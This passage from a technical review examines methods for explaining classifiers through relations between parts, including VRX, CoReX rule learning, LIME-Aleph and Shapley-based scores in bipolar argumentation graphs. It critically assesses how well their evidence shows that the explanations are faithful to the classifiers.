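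The test provides much less evidence about arrangement. VRX attributed 5 of the errors to concepts, 6 to structure and 108 to both, so at least 109 of the 114 corrected errors were ones it had attributed partly or wholly to structure. If the new patches went exactly where the old ones had been, the classifier recovered without any change in arrangement, so the arrangement can't have been what kept those images wrong. If the patches also moved, the test changed both the patches and their arrangement. We can't tell in either case whether the structural diagnosis was correct.

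In another experiment, Ge and colleagues used VRX to diagnose a ResNet-18 network that sorted vehicles into three classes with 50% accuracy. Adding training images with new poses raised the accuracy to 60%, while adding more images in the same pose left it at 50%, so the amount of data doesn't explain the gain. The training set evidently lacked variety in pose, and finding this weakness was useful. But new poses often help a classifier, whether or not they were chosen using an explanation, and the improved network was newly trained, so the experiment doesn't test any individual score. A new pose changes both how parts look and where they lie, so the gain can't be attributed to arrangement.

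Only the small demonstration with the fire engine's moved wheels isolates the effect of arrangement. Moving a wheel changes the coordinates that VRX puts on the wheel's edges, so the drop in their scores shows that the second network uses those coordinates. It would also help to know how far the classifier's own score for "fire engine" fell on the edited photograph. If it barely changed, the edge scores reflect the second network's behavior rather than the classifier's.

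Such differences are hard to notice in ordinary photographs, because most classes can be recognised from their parts alone. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024), an earlier paper on CoReX, therefore calls for more data sets in which the class depends on how concepts are related, not only on whether they are present.

### Editing the graph and training the classifier again

Later systems let people correct the graph. One, by He and colleagues, computes scores with VRX's formula, shows users a class's concept graph, and lets them replace concepts and add or delete edges. A new graph network then learns from the edited graphs and the correct labels. Finally, a copy of the original classifier learns from two teachers, the new graph network for the edited classes and the original classifier for the rest.

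They tested this on 30 classes of military equipment, with 70 training and 70 test images per class. The original classifier often confused three aircraft carriers. They also ran the whole procedure with unedited graphs to separate the effect of the edits from that of the extra training.

| Class | Original | Retrained, no edits | Retrained, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 001 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
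| Type 002 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Admiral Kuznetsov | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The unedited graphs brought no improvement, so the gain of about 12 more correct images out of 210 seems to come from the edits. For Type 002, the users changed only edges. They deleted one between the front of the cabin and the ship's island, and added a two-way connection between the front of the cabin and the edge of the deck. This comes closer than VRX's own tests to showing that relations matter. However, the three classes compete with each other, and users also replaced concepts in the other two graphs, which could have improved the results for Type 002.

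*A Graphical Framework for Knowledge Exchange between Humans and Neural Networks* extends the approach to six tasks, including cats, cars and buildings. Participants chose the best four concepts from 25 candidates and could then change the edges. Compared with the original networks, accuracy rose by 3.31 to 10.00 percentage points on the edited classes and by 0.55 to 3.61 points over all classes in each task. In one example, users removed the edge between a cheetah's body and tail because their relative position varies too much to be reliable.

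These gains show that people can use a concept graph to improve a classifier, but not that the graph was faithful to the classifier before the edit. Someone who replaces a patch of grass with a zebra's stripes supplies useful knowledge even if the original network never relied on grass. The manuscript cites the 2021 experiments as evidence that the graphs reveal the original network's reasoning, so the case for faithfulness still rests mainly on the 119 images.

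### Graphs without an imitation

More recent methods produce graphs without training a second network to imitate the first. The simplest is C-RAG, from 2025, which Azam, Sanjeewani and colleagues, in *Unified graph-based framework for visual explainability in convolutional neural networks*, present as a way to show dependencies between features. Their algorithm computes two heatmaps of the original classifier, one with Grad-CAM and one with Integrated Gradients, and divides each into clusters, typically the four quadrants of the image. The weight of the edge between quadrants i and j is

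weight(i, j) = mean(Cᵢ × Cⱼ) + mean(Iᵢ × Iⱼ)

where C and I are the values in the two heatmaps. This avoids the imitation problem, but the weight doesn't measure a relation in any of the senses used here. Two quadrants with high values get a strong edge even if their effects on the class simply add up, so the weight isn't a joint effect. If the contents of the two quadrants trade places and their heatmap values move with them, the product stays the same, so it isn't an arrangement score either.

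Azam and colleagues report that C-RAG does better than other heatmap methods on many measures, but these are standard heatmap tests, and none of them changes an edge in C-RAG's graph. One measure, based on randomising the network's weights, has the same value for all four methods compared (0.0384 on ResNet18), so it can't support the claim that the graph adds anything.

A second approach makes the graph part of the classifier. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) does this with a system called G-CBM. A fixed image network encodes regions of the picture, and a matrix factorisation finds concepts without labels. These concepts become the nodes of a fully connected graph, from which a graph attention network makes the prediction. The explanation therefore applies to the model that makes the decision, at least from the concepts onwards. But each node starts as an average over the image regions, weighted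 by how strongly each region shows the concept. This average includes no coordinates and discards the order of the regions, so the edges can't represent "spout right of handle" unless the region features contain information about position.

In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) address the mixing that makes VRX's node scores ambiguous. They study vision transformers, networks in which every patch of an image exchanges information with every other patch. In five existing classifiers whose explanations are based on image parts, they replaced a part with the average colour and found that 66% to 86% of the evidence credited to it remained. That evidence must have come largely from the rest of the image. When they encoded each part alone, the classifiers' accuracy on bird photographs fell by 33 to 82 percentage points.

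Their own classifier, IsoPartFormer, encodes each of six parts separately and each of the 15 pairs from its two parts only. It uses no message passing, because that would mix the parts again. The class score is an exact sum:

class score = Σ (terms for parts) + Σ (terms for pairs)

Each term measures how closely a part or pair resembles a learned prototype of the class. To explain a prediction, Tomczyk and colleagues subtract from each term its average over the next three most likely classes. A positive score means the part or pair favours the predicted class over those three classes on average.

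They then removed parts from 200 test images and compared the effects with the scores. The rank correlation was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. This is strong evidence that the part scores are faithful to this particular classifier. The classifier is only slightly less accurate than the same design with unrestricted exchange between patches (91.9% versus 92.6% on the bird photographs). However, the method requires training a new classifier, so it can't explain one that is already in use.

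The evidence for the pairs is weaker. Before the final stage of training, adding them raised accuracy from 89.2% to 90.0% overall, and by 2.9 points on the quarter of images where the parts alone were most ambiguous. Training also encourages every pair to identify the class by itself, so a pair's term can be high because one of its two parts is distinctive, which means the term isn't strictly a joint effect.

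Judging from the design, the term for a pair of parts also does not seem to measure their arrangement. IsoPartFormer shifts each part to the centre of its own coordinate grid before encoding it, and the pair's representation combines the two encodings without restoring the distance or direction between the parts. Moving a bird's bill to its tail should therefore leave the pair's term almost unchanged, as long as the program still identifies both parts.

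## Describing relations between image parts with learned rules

The edge scores in VRX come from a second neural network, which is hardly easier to interpret than the first. A person can check a logical rule such as "it is a teapot if the spout is right of the handle" by looking at the picture. Rules can also express conditions that heatmaps don't show. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid, 2021) gives the example of a wheel rim that passes inspection because all its blowholes are smaller than 0.5 mm.

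LIME-Aleph and CoReX both learn rules from a classifier's outputs. LIME-Aleph rearranges the image and runs the classifier again, while CoReX identifies the image parts from the network's internals without changing the images.

### Swapping image parts with LIME-Aleph

Rabold, Deininger and colleagues (2019), in *Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts*, explain one prediction at a time:

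1. LIME divides the picture into patches, hides random selections of them, and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs. The program keeps the few patches with the highest weights for the class.
2. The program records each patch's colour and the relations between the patches, such as "left of" or "directly on".
3. For each relation, it swaps the two patches in the picture and works out which relations now hold.
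4. It runs the classifier on the new picture. If the probability of the class is at least 0.8, the picture becomes a positive example, and otherwise a negative one.
5. Aleph, a program that learns rules, looks for a rule that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones.

Swapping patches changes their arrangement but keeps them all in the image, and the output comes from the original classifier. This makes the evidence more direct than a score computed on a model that imitates the classifier.

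Rabold and colleagues tried the method on small pictures of coloured squares against a red background. They trained a network to recognise a green square to the left of a blue one, which it did with 93.47% accuracy on validation pictures. For one picture, the program kept three patches and produced three positive and four negative examples. Aleph found the rule that a green square is left of a blue one, which classified all seven examples correctly.

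The seven examples are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they include at most four different pictures. Three patches form three pairs, so only three swaps are possible, and the original is the fourth picture. The program repeats a swap for each relation between the two patches, for example once for "green left of blue" and once for "blue right of green".

In the second, harder experiment, a tower had a blue square at the bottom, with a cyan and a green square stacked on it in either order. The network reached 98.70% accuracy, but Aleph's rule fitted only nine of the 11 examples (81.82%). The rule required only that the cyan square lie on another square. The counts are consistent with a tower that has green on top, cyan in the middle and blue at the bottom. Swapping green and blue in such a tower puts green at the bottom. The result is not a tower, but the rule still accepts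 it. This picture occurs twice among the 11 examples, which accounts for both errors.

When the program kept four patches, the rule became "cyan above blue". Rabold and colleagues call the tower rules too general. For example, a stack with cyan on top, blue in the middle and green at the bottom satisfies the new rule but is not a tower. Producing that stack from the original takes two swaps, and LIME-Aleph makes only one at a time.

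The method also needs patches that can be swapped with each other, which is simple on a grid of squares but not in a photograph of a teapot. Rabold and colleagues suggested using the network's inner layers to find the parts instead.

### Faces with scrambled features

Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid trained detectors for pre-defined concepts, such as eyes, on a network's intermediate outputs, and learned rules about the positions of the detected parts. The rules described the network's overall behavior rather than a single prediction.

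The Picasso data set, built to test the method, contains pictures of natural and scrambled faces. The researchers covered the features of photographed faces with a skin-like texture, then pasted in eyes, noses and mouths cut from other photographs. Both the natural and the scrambled faces contain pasted features, so a network can't use signs of pasting to tell the classes apart. Three different networks, each trained on 18,002 of these pictures, classified more than 99% of the test pictures correctly.

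Both classes contain the same parts, so a network with that accuracy must respond to position. But it doesn't have to compare the parts with each other. Because all the faces are seen from the front, it might instead learn that a mouth belongs in the lower part of the picture, wherever the nose is. Accuracy on this data set therefore doesn't show which relation the network uses.

### How CoReX scores the parts

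CoReX, the method in *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept*, doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. Its concepts, the filters in the network's last convolutional layer, get their scores from concept relevance propagation (CRP). CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, in which each unit's share of the output goes to the units below in proportion to what each contributed:

R(i) = Σⱼ [ aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ] · R(j)

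Here aᵢ is the activation of the lower unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to the upper unit j, and R(j) is the relevance that j has already received. Suppose an upper unit has a relevance of 4 and receives 3 from one lower unit and −1 from another, a total of 2. The lower units get 3/2 × 4 = 6 and −1/2 × 4 = −2, which again add up to 4. CoReX uses a variant that adds a small number to the denominator so the shares don't become huge when the total is close to 0.

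A filter responds at many positions p in the picture, so the contribution score of concept c is a sum over positions:

R(c) = Σₚ R(p, c)

The method also applies to data other than photographs. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) uses the same sum to score filters in a network that takes genetic sequences as input and has one output per cell type.

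CRP locates a concept in the picture by blocking every filter in the layer except the concept's own and continuing the backward pass to the pixels. To help people name the concept, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, collect the pictures in which its filter had the most relevance for a class. They prefer these to the pictures that activate the filter most, because a strong activation may have little effect on the output. In a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, an ordinary heatmap mainly highlighted the head, but the filter with the highest score responded to the dotted pattern of the plumage.

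These relevance scores divide the output among the filters but don't measure the effect of removing one. Switching off a filter with a score of 6 may lower the output by more or less than 6, because the later layers aren't linear.

A single filter can also encode how things are arranged. Achtibat and colleagues label one filter in VGG16, a widely used image network, "animal on branch". In one picture, it depended on filters in lower layers for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. Its score is a concept score, although its label describes how two things are arranged. CoReX examines the same layer of VGG16, so part of the network's response to arrangement may be counted in the concept scores instead of appearing as a relation.

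### From scored parts to a rule

CoReX discards filters whose scores fall below a threshold, set for each data set at a chosen quantile of the scores. It outlines the area where each remaining concept is relevant, then compares the outlines. One concept is "right of" another if its centre is further right, even by a single pixel. Other relations describe compass directions, distance, touching, overlapping, and lying between two parts. CoReX stores each concept and relation as a fact about the picture, together with the signs of the concepts' scores.

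The final step is inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that takes facts about examples and returns if-then rules. Consider four invented pictures:

| Picture | Network's answer | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Teapot | Spout; handle; spout right of handle |
| 2 | Teapot | Spout; handle; flowers; spout right of handle |
| 3 | Vase | Handle; flowers |
| 4 | Vase | Spout; handle; spout left of handle |

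Aleph, which CoReX also uses, picks one teapot, say picture 2, and builds the most specific rule that fits it, with all four facts as conditions. It then searches for a more general rule by removing conditions. Without the flowers, the rule also fits picture 1. If Aleph removed the position as well, the rule would fit picture 4, which is a vase, so the position stays. Aleph sets aside the teapots that the rule covers and repeats the process with the rest until none are left. The classes are the network's answers, not the true ones, so the rules can reproduce the network's mistakes.

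In Prolog, a programming language for logic, the rule for the teapot looks like this:

```
is_class(A) :-
    right_of(A, pos(A, spout), pos(A, handle)).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", `A` stands for any picture, and `pos` marks a concept with a positive score. The single condition implies that both parts are present, so the rule doesn't need to list them separately.

A rule this compact is easy to over-interpret. A program that prefers short rules may choose a condition on the position of two parts because it requires both to be present, even if their position makes no difference. The rules that CoReX learned from test photographs of men and women may be an example. One of its three most widely applicable rules for "male" says that a face is male if concept 259 is above concept 417, which held for 144 faces. Another has 259 below 417, which held for 25. The published rules omit the signs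 of the concepts. If the signs are the same in both rules, the relative position of these two concepts makes almost no difference, because nearly any face that contains both is classed as male.

Whether a relation appears in a rule also depends on the pictures used for comparison. Without picture 4, Aleph could separate the teapots from the vase with "has a spout".

### Coverage as a grade for a relation

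CoReX assigns graded, signed scores only to concepts. A rule either includes a relation or omits it, and the signs in the rule belong to the concepts.

One could score a relation by its rule's coverage, the number of positive examples that the rule fits. The leading teapot rule, "concept 27 above concept 311", covers 97 of the 161 pictures that the network classified as teapots, or 60%. Coverage measures how common the arrangement is among those pictures, not how far the class score would fall if the arrangement changed. If more of the teapots faced left, "spout right of handle" would have lower coverage even with the same network.

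Coverage also depends on how the relation is defined. For concepts 30 and 9, the rule with "middle right of" covers 89 teapots, but the rule with "right of" covers 52. The leading rules also differ between sets of pictures. CoReX learned separate rules from the training and test pictures for scrambled faces, female faces, male faces and tissue samples. Of the 12 leading rules from the training pictures, three for each class, only "concept 259 above concept 417" for male faces was also in the top three on the test pictures.

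Other logical methods attach numbers to relations directly. In *Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors*, Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues (2022) build a network in which each node stands for a relational statement, such as "this train has a car that is both short and closed". They learn the weights between nodes by gradient descent and use the network to explain other classifiers on ten data sets. Probabilistic logic programs, which Finzel and colleagues mention as an alternative to Aleph, learn a probability for each rule. In both cases the numbers belong to the substitute model, so their faithfulness to the classifier has to be tested separately.

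LIME-Aleph comes closer to a contribution score for an arrangement, although it doesn't report one. It has the classifier's output before and after each swap, but it reduces the second to "at least 0.8" or "below 0.8". Subtracting the second output from the first would give a signed, graded score for the change in arrangement. If a swap lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, for example, the score would be 0.80. Because a swap can change several relations at once, the score would measure their combined effect.

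### Agreement between the rules and the network

Finzel and colleagues applied CoReX to scrambled faces, photographs of men and women, teapots and vases, and samples of healthy and cancerous tissue. Agreement between the rules and the networks ranged from 0.986 to 1.000. The lowest figure, for the scrambled-face training pictures, means seven mismatches in 500.

The networks were trained and tested on separate pictures, but CoReX learned new rules from the test pictures, using 31 face concepts instead of 44. The agreement figures therefore appear to measure how well the rules fit the pictures they were learned from. A long list of narrow rules can score well on such a measure. On the face training pictures, the three broadest rules covered only 44, 43 and 40 of the 257 pictures that the network classified as natural faces.

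Finzel and colleagues also tried Popper, another rule learner, with two sets of restrictions on the rules' form. Agreement with the network ranged from 0.846 to 1.000. For the same teapot network, one version used three concepts and the other used 370, and both agreed with the network on every picture. Agreement therefore can't show which of these concepts, or which relations, the network uses.

In *Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information*, Srinivasan, Vig and Bain (2018) used experts' judgments about which terms were relevant to help choose among logical explanations that predicted a network's answers equally well. This is a sensible way to get a readable explanation, but it favours what experts already expect, whether or not the network works that way.

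### Masking the concepts in the rules

Finzel and colleagues also ran their filter-masking test on the female faces and the tissue samples. In the table, irrelevant concepts are those below the relevance threshold, and masking a concept means setting its filter to 0.

| Pictures | Filters masked: irrelevant only | F1 | Filters masked: irrelevant and rule concepts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled faces, training | 164 | 0.992 | 208 | 0.299 |
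| Scrambled faces, test | 162 | 0.992 | 193 | 0.669 |
| Female faces, training | 8 | 0.991 | 18 | 0.944 |
| Female faces, test | 5 | 0.871 | 15 | 0.808 |
| Teapots, training | 14 | 1.000 | 24 | 1.000 |
| Tissue, training | 1,378 | 0.987 | 1,384 | 0.987 |
| Tissue, test | 1,367 | 0.937 | 1,374 | 0.937 |

The drop for the scrambled faces is large, and the result for the female faces is in the same direction. Nothing changed for the teapots, and almost nothing changed for the tissue samples. Finzel and colleagues say the results don't perfectly support their hypothesis but "highly support it", and they conclude that the arrangement of the concepts contributes to the network's performance.

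The design can't support the conclusion about arrangement, because masking a concept also removes its position. CoReX lets users forbid a concept or relation, but only in the rule learner. One rule for female faces relied on an artefact at the border of a picture. After Finzel and colleagues forbade it, Aleph found new rules that covered all the earlier pictures except the one with the artefact. The network didn't change, so this experiment shows that the rules can be replaced, but not that the network uses their relations.

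The comparison for the concepts also lacks a control. On the face training pictures, 348 of the 512 filters passed the relevance threshold, and the rules used 44 of them, leaving 304 unused. Masking those 44 along with the 164 irrelevant filters removes more of the network than masking the irrelevant filters alone, and the additional filters are more relevant by CoReX's own measure. The concepts in the leading rules usually had scores near the top of the ranking. A control would replace the 44 with 44 of the 304 unused filters, chosen to have similar scores. If F1 fell just as far, the drop would support the CRP scores but give no reason to prefer the concepts in the rules. Finzel and colleagues list the number of concepts in each group in an appendix but report no such control.

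The test set has equal numbers of natural and scrambled faces, so a network that classified every picture as natural would have an F1 of 0.667, almost the same as the 0.669 in the table. The damage may therefore be as complete on the test pictures as on the training pictures, but with errors in the opposite direction. The face network has only one output, and masking may only push that output across the cut-off between the classes. Recording the class scores before and after masking would show whether the network still ranked natural faces above scrambled ones.

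Aleph's rules missed only one teapot, in a picture where the spout's score fell below the threshold. The network still recognised that teapot, which is consistent with the unchanged F1 for teapots.

### The study with bird experts

Finzel and colleagues also asked four people with experience in bird identification to rank explanations by usefulness. The explanations were for networks that distinguished pairs of sparrow species or pairs of blackbird species. The experts ranked 64 explanations, half for sparrows and half for blackbirds, in sets of four. Each set contained a heatmap, a rule in words, a combination of the two, and an official description of the species. The experts ranked the combined explanations and the official descriptions above heatmaps or rules alone.

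The experts agreed moderately about the sparrows (Krippendorff's α = 0.70) but very little about the blackbirds (α = 0.18). An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ratings give about 0. Because only four experts gave ratings, their preference for combined explanations is a reasonable first result for the sparrows and a weak one for the blackbirds.

The ranking is not evidence of faithfulness, because the experts ranked the official descriptions among the most useful even though those descriptions were not based on the networks. An explanation can help someone tell two sparrows apart without describing how the network distinguishes them.

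### Work since CoReX

*Toward trustworthy AI with integrative explainable AI frameworks* (Finzel, 2025), a later paper by CoReX's first author, proposes combining heatmaps, concepts, rules and dialogue with the user. In one example, doctors compare learned rules with medical classifications that define a tumour's depth by its position relative to other tissue. This comparison would reveal a rule that contradicts medical knowledge. If the rule comes from a surrogate, someone still has to find out whether the error comes from the classifier or the surrogate.

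*Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks* (2026) presents γILP, which learns rules from images without labels for the objects in them. It groups similar objects and trains the whole system by gradient descent, whereas Aleph searches through possible rules. γILP performed well on several data sets, including artificial pictures of simple shapes, but the paper leaves rules with spatial information to future work.

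## Scoring arguments, attacks and supports in an argument graph

A relation in an argument graph can have a graded effect, whereas a learned rule either contains a relation or leaves it out. The nodes of the graph are arguments, which are statements such as "this transaction is fraudulent", and each edge is an attack or a support from one argument to another. Every argument has an initial strength between 0 and 1. A fixed procedure then computes final strengths from the initial strengths, the attacks and the supports. Researchers call such a graph a quantitative bipolar argumentation graph, where "bipolar" refers to the two kinds of edge.

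Such a graph can act as a classifier. If one argument is the claim that an input belongs to a class, its final strength is the class score. The topic is the argument whose strength we want to explain. Scores for the other arguments are feature scores, and scores for attacks and supports are edge scores.

### Computing final strengths with DF-QuAD

Suppose the topic is "the phone is a good buy". The argument "the phone is heavy" attacks it, and "the phone has a big battery" supports "the phone is heavy". All three start with a score of 0.5.

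DF-QuAD, one of several rules in use, starts with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and works towards the topic. For each argument, it first combines the final strengths of the attackers and supporters:

combined = Π (1 − attacker's strength) − Π (1 − supporter's strength)

A product over no arguments counts as 1. The rule then adjusts the initial strength:

final = initial + initial · combined, if combined is negative

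final = initial + (1 − initial) · combined, if combined is positive

Nothing attacks or supports "big battery", so its strength stays at 0.5. "Heavy" has one supporter and no attackers, so its combined value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The topic has one attacker and no supporters, so its combined value is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 and its final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125.

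### Four scores for one argument

Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, compare four ways to score an argument's effect on a topic. Three of them are the removal, Shapley and gradient scores, applied to arguments. The gradient is taken with respect to the argument's initial strength. The fourth, intrinsic removal, first cuts every edge that leads into the argument and then measures the effect of removing it. For the phone, the scores are:

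| Score | Heavy | Big battery |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without "heavy", the topic returns to 0.5, so the removal score of "heavy" is 0.125 − 0.5 = −0.375. Part of that effect comes from the battery, which raised "heavy" from 0.5 to 0.75. If we cut the battery's support first, "heavy" stays at 0.5 and lowers the topic only to 0.25, so its intrinsic removal score is −0.25. The Shapley value averages these two effects, because "heavy" may join the graph before or after the battery. The Shapley values always add up to the topic's total change, here −0.375. The intrinsic removal scores have the same sum in this graph, but not in every graph.

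Intrinsic removal must cut the edges but keep the arguments they come from. An earlier version, by Delobelle and Villata, deleted the attackers of the argument being scored. Al Anaissy, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Impact Measures for Gradual Argumentation Semantics*, point out that those attackers may also affect the topic by other routes. In one of their graphs, which contains only attacks, the earlier version gives an argument a score of 0 and the corrected one gives 0.015.

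### When removal and gradient disagree

Now let the battery support three arguments. "The phone lasts long" supports the topic, while "the phone is heavy" and "the phone is expensive" attack it. These three start at 0, so they have only the strength that the battery gives them, and the topic starts at 0.5. Apart from the phone, this is the introductory example of Kampik and colleagues. If the battery's strength is x, each of the three also ends at x, and the topic's final strength is

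0.5 − 0.5 · x(1 − x)

For x = 0.5, the topic argument has a final strength of 0.375. Removing the battery argument raises it to 0.5, so the removal score is −0.125. But strengthening the battery argument also raises the topic's final strength. Kampik and colleagues conclude that no single score can match the sign of both effects.

At exactly 0.5, however, the topic is at its lowest point, so the gradient is 0 and weakening the battery also raises the topic. At x = 0.6, the removal score (−0.12) and the Shapley value (−0.09) are negative, but the gradient is positive (+0.10). This kind of conflict also occurs under rules other than DF-QuAD. Under the quadratic energy rule, Kampik and colleagues found an argument with a removal score of −0.011 and a gradient of +0.030.

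Both signs are correct. An advertiser deciding whether to mention the battery needs the removal score, while one who has already mentioned it and can add evidence needs the gradient. Even a battery argument of strength 1, however, only brings the topic back to 0.5. The same difficulty arose with the anomaly detector, whose output also falls and then rises.

### The principles and what they settle

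Kampik and colleagues checked the four scores against a list of principles under five rules for computing strengths. In the table, "yes" means the score satisfies the principle under all five rules, and "no" means it fails under all five. The results cover graphs without cycles.

| Principle | Removal | Intrinsic removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An argument with no path to the topic scores 0 (directionality) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
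| If the topic's strength changes, some argument has a non-zero score (contribution existence) | Two rules | Two rules | Yes | Two rules |
| The scores add up to the topic's change (quantitative contribution existence) | No | No | Yes | No |
| The sign matches the effect of removing the argument (counterfactuality) | Yes | No | No | No |
| The sign matches the effect of a small change in initial strength (local faithfulness) | No | No | No | Yes |

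No score satisfies every principle. Some scores satisfy a principle by definition, since counterfactuality describes what a removal score measures and local faithfulness describes a gradient. Kampik and colleagues acknowledge that they could have written a principle to suit intrinsic removal but considered this pointless. The table can therefore help someone choose a score for a particular question, but it doesn't rank the scores.

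In one DF-QuAD graph, an argument has a Shapley value of +0.0021, although removing it would raise the topic argument's strength by 0.0109. A reader could wrongly infer from the positive sign that removing the argument would lower that strength.

Removal and gradient scores can also miss a large effect. Suppose two attackers, each with strength 1, attack a topic that starts at 0.5. Under DF-QuAD the topic falls to 0, and either attacker alone would have been enough. Removing or slightly weakening one attacker changes nothing, so both methods give each attacker a score of 0, while the Shapley value gives each −0.25. The same problem develops gradually as supporters are added. With ten supporters of strength 1 under the quadratic energy rule, each has a Shapley value of about 0.05, but its removal and gradient scores are almost 0.

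A film rating example shows how much the choice matters. Kampik and colleagues scored a small graph from earlier work on the review aggregator Rotten Tomatoes. Acting and directing support the film, writing attacks it, and two individual actors support acting. The film's final strength is 0.85.

| Argument | Removal | Shapley value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.176 |
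| Directing | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.156 |
| Second actor | 0.011 | 0.006 | 0.159 |
| Writing | −0.004 | −0.008 | −0.210 |

The removal, gradient and Shapley scores agree in sign for every argument, but writing matters least by removal and most by gradient. Under DF-QuAD, these two scores imply that the writing argument had an initial strength of only about 0.02. The reviews hardly criticised the writing, but the rating would change a lot if they did. Directing ranks above the second actor by Shapley value but below by removal.

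### Making the attacks and supports the players

The battery's Shapley value of −0.09 merges three effects, one of which is good for the topic. Yin, Potyka and Toni (2024), in *Explaining Arguments' Strength*, separate them by scoring edges. In their relation attribution explanations, the players of the Shapley game are the attacks and supports, while all arguments stay in the graph. The value of a set of edges is the topic's final strength when the graph has only those edges. For the battery with strength 0.6, the scores are:

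| Edge | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Big battery → lasts long | Support | 0.15 |
| Lasts long → good buy | Support | 0.15 |
| Big battery → heavy | Support | −0.105 |
| Heavy → good buy | Attack | −0.105 |
| Big battery → expensive | Support | −0.105 |
| Expensive → good buy | Attack | −0.105 |

The scores add up to −0.12, the total change in the topic. They show that the battery helps by making the phone last long and hurts by making it heavy and expensive. A support can also have a negative score, in this case because it strengthens an attacker.

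Edge scores add no information if each argument has only one outgoing edge. Deleting an argument then has the same effect on the topic as deleting its edge, so the edge's score equals the argument's Shapley value. In the first phone graph, the two edges get −0.3125 and −0.0625, the same scores as their arguments.

Yin and colleagues prove that the sign of an edge's score is reliable when the edge has only one route to the topic. Deleting an edge with a positive score then never raises the topic's strength, and deleting one with a negative score never lowers it. Argument scores based on Shapley values lack this guarantee. The proof assumes that an attack never strengthens its target and a support never weakens it, which holds for the common rules. If the rest of the route contains an even number of attacks, a support can't score below 0 and an attack can't score above 0, while an odd number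 reverses this.

The guarantee fails when the edge's target reaches the topic by several routes, so it would not cover an edge leading into "big battery". Even where the sign is guaranteed, the size of a score differs from the effect of deleting the edge. In the main example of Yin and colleagues, a support has a score of 0.169, but deleting it lowers the topic's strength by only 0.117.

### Sampling sets of edges

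The number of sets doubles with each edge, so Yin and colleagues estimate each score from random sets. For an edge r, a program can proceed as follows:

1. It shuffles all the edges and keeps those that come before r.
2. It computes the topic's strength with the kept edges, then again with r added.
3. It repeats this N times and averages the differences.

Shuffling gives each set the probability that the Shapley formula requires. Picking every set with equal probability would estimate a different quantity. The published pseudocode counts N down to 0 and then divides by N, so an implementation needs a separate counter.

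On random graphs, the estimates usually settled within a few hundred samples. For graphs with 15 arguments and 25 edges, each iteration took about 0.9 milliseconds if the graph had no cycles and 14 milliseconds if it did.

### A fraud detector and a language model

Yin and colleagues applied the method to a graph that Chi and colleagues had built to detect fraud in online shopping. The graph has 48 arguments and 47 edges. Because the edges have about 140 trillion subsets, they used 1,000 samples per edge. Every argument started with a strength of 0.5. The topic argument, "It is a fraud case", ended at 0.254, below the 0.5 threshold for fraud, so the graph classified the case as legitimate.

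Twenty-nine edges had positive scores and 18 had negative ones. An attack directly on the topic had the largest negative score, −0.456, and a direct support had the largest positive score, 0.255. Together these two edges accounted for −0.20 of the topic's total change of −0.25. The smallest scores, below 0.0001 in magnitude, belonged to edges far from the topic.

These scores are a reasonable summary of the decision, but they don't show that scoring relations has an advantage. The fraud graph is a tree, in which each argument has one outgoing edge, so its 47 edge scores are the Shapley values of 47 arguments, apart from sampling error.

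In the second case, Yin and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for arguments about the claim that "It is easy for children to learn a foreign language well". One argument attacks the claim because children lack cognitive maturity. Two support it, one because young brains are adaptable and the other because early immersion helps. The maturity argument also attacks the immersion argument, and the brain argument also supports the immersion argument, so the graph isn't a tree. GPT-3.5 gave a confidence for each argument, which was used as that argument's initial strength. The quadratic energy rule raised the claim's strength from 0.80 to 0.90.

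The brain argument's direct support for the claim scored 0.113, while its support for the immersion argument scored only 0.008. The maturity argument's direct attack on the claim scored −0.108. The maturity argument also has an indirect route to the claim, through its attack on the immersion argument. Yin and colleagues add the scores of the two edges on this route to get 0.088 and conclude that it contributes positively to the claim.

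This sum is positive even though the maturity argument can only hurt the claim along the second route, where it weakens a supporter. The sum includes the support from the immersion argument, which has a strength of its own and would help the claim even without the maturity argument. Adding edge scores along a route therefore doesn't give the effect of the argument at its start. Yin and colleagues note that the attack on the immersion argument has a negative score by itself. That score is the one to report for the maturity argument's effect along this route.

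### Scores for sets of arguments

Two arguments can each lower a topic's strength separately but raise it together. Naudot, Brännström and colleagues (2026), in *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles*, found a graph where this happens and extended the four contribution functions to sets. For example, the removal score of a set is the topic's strength minus its strength when all the set's members are removed.

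We can build a similar case from the phone example by changing the topic to "the phone is a poor buy", so that "lasts long" now attacks it and "heavy" and "expensive" support it. "Big battery" now starts at 0 and has two supporters, a data sheet and a product test, each of strength 0.5. Under DF-QuAD, the topic ends at 0.5 with neither source, 0.625 with one and 0.594 with both. Each source has a removal score of −0.031, but the two together have a score of +0.094.

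The set score gives the total effect of having both sources, not their interaction. An interaction index uses the four-output difference, which for these sources is 0.594 − 0.625 − 0.625 + 0.5 = −0.156.

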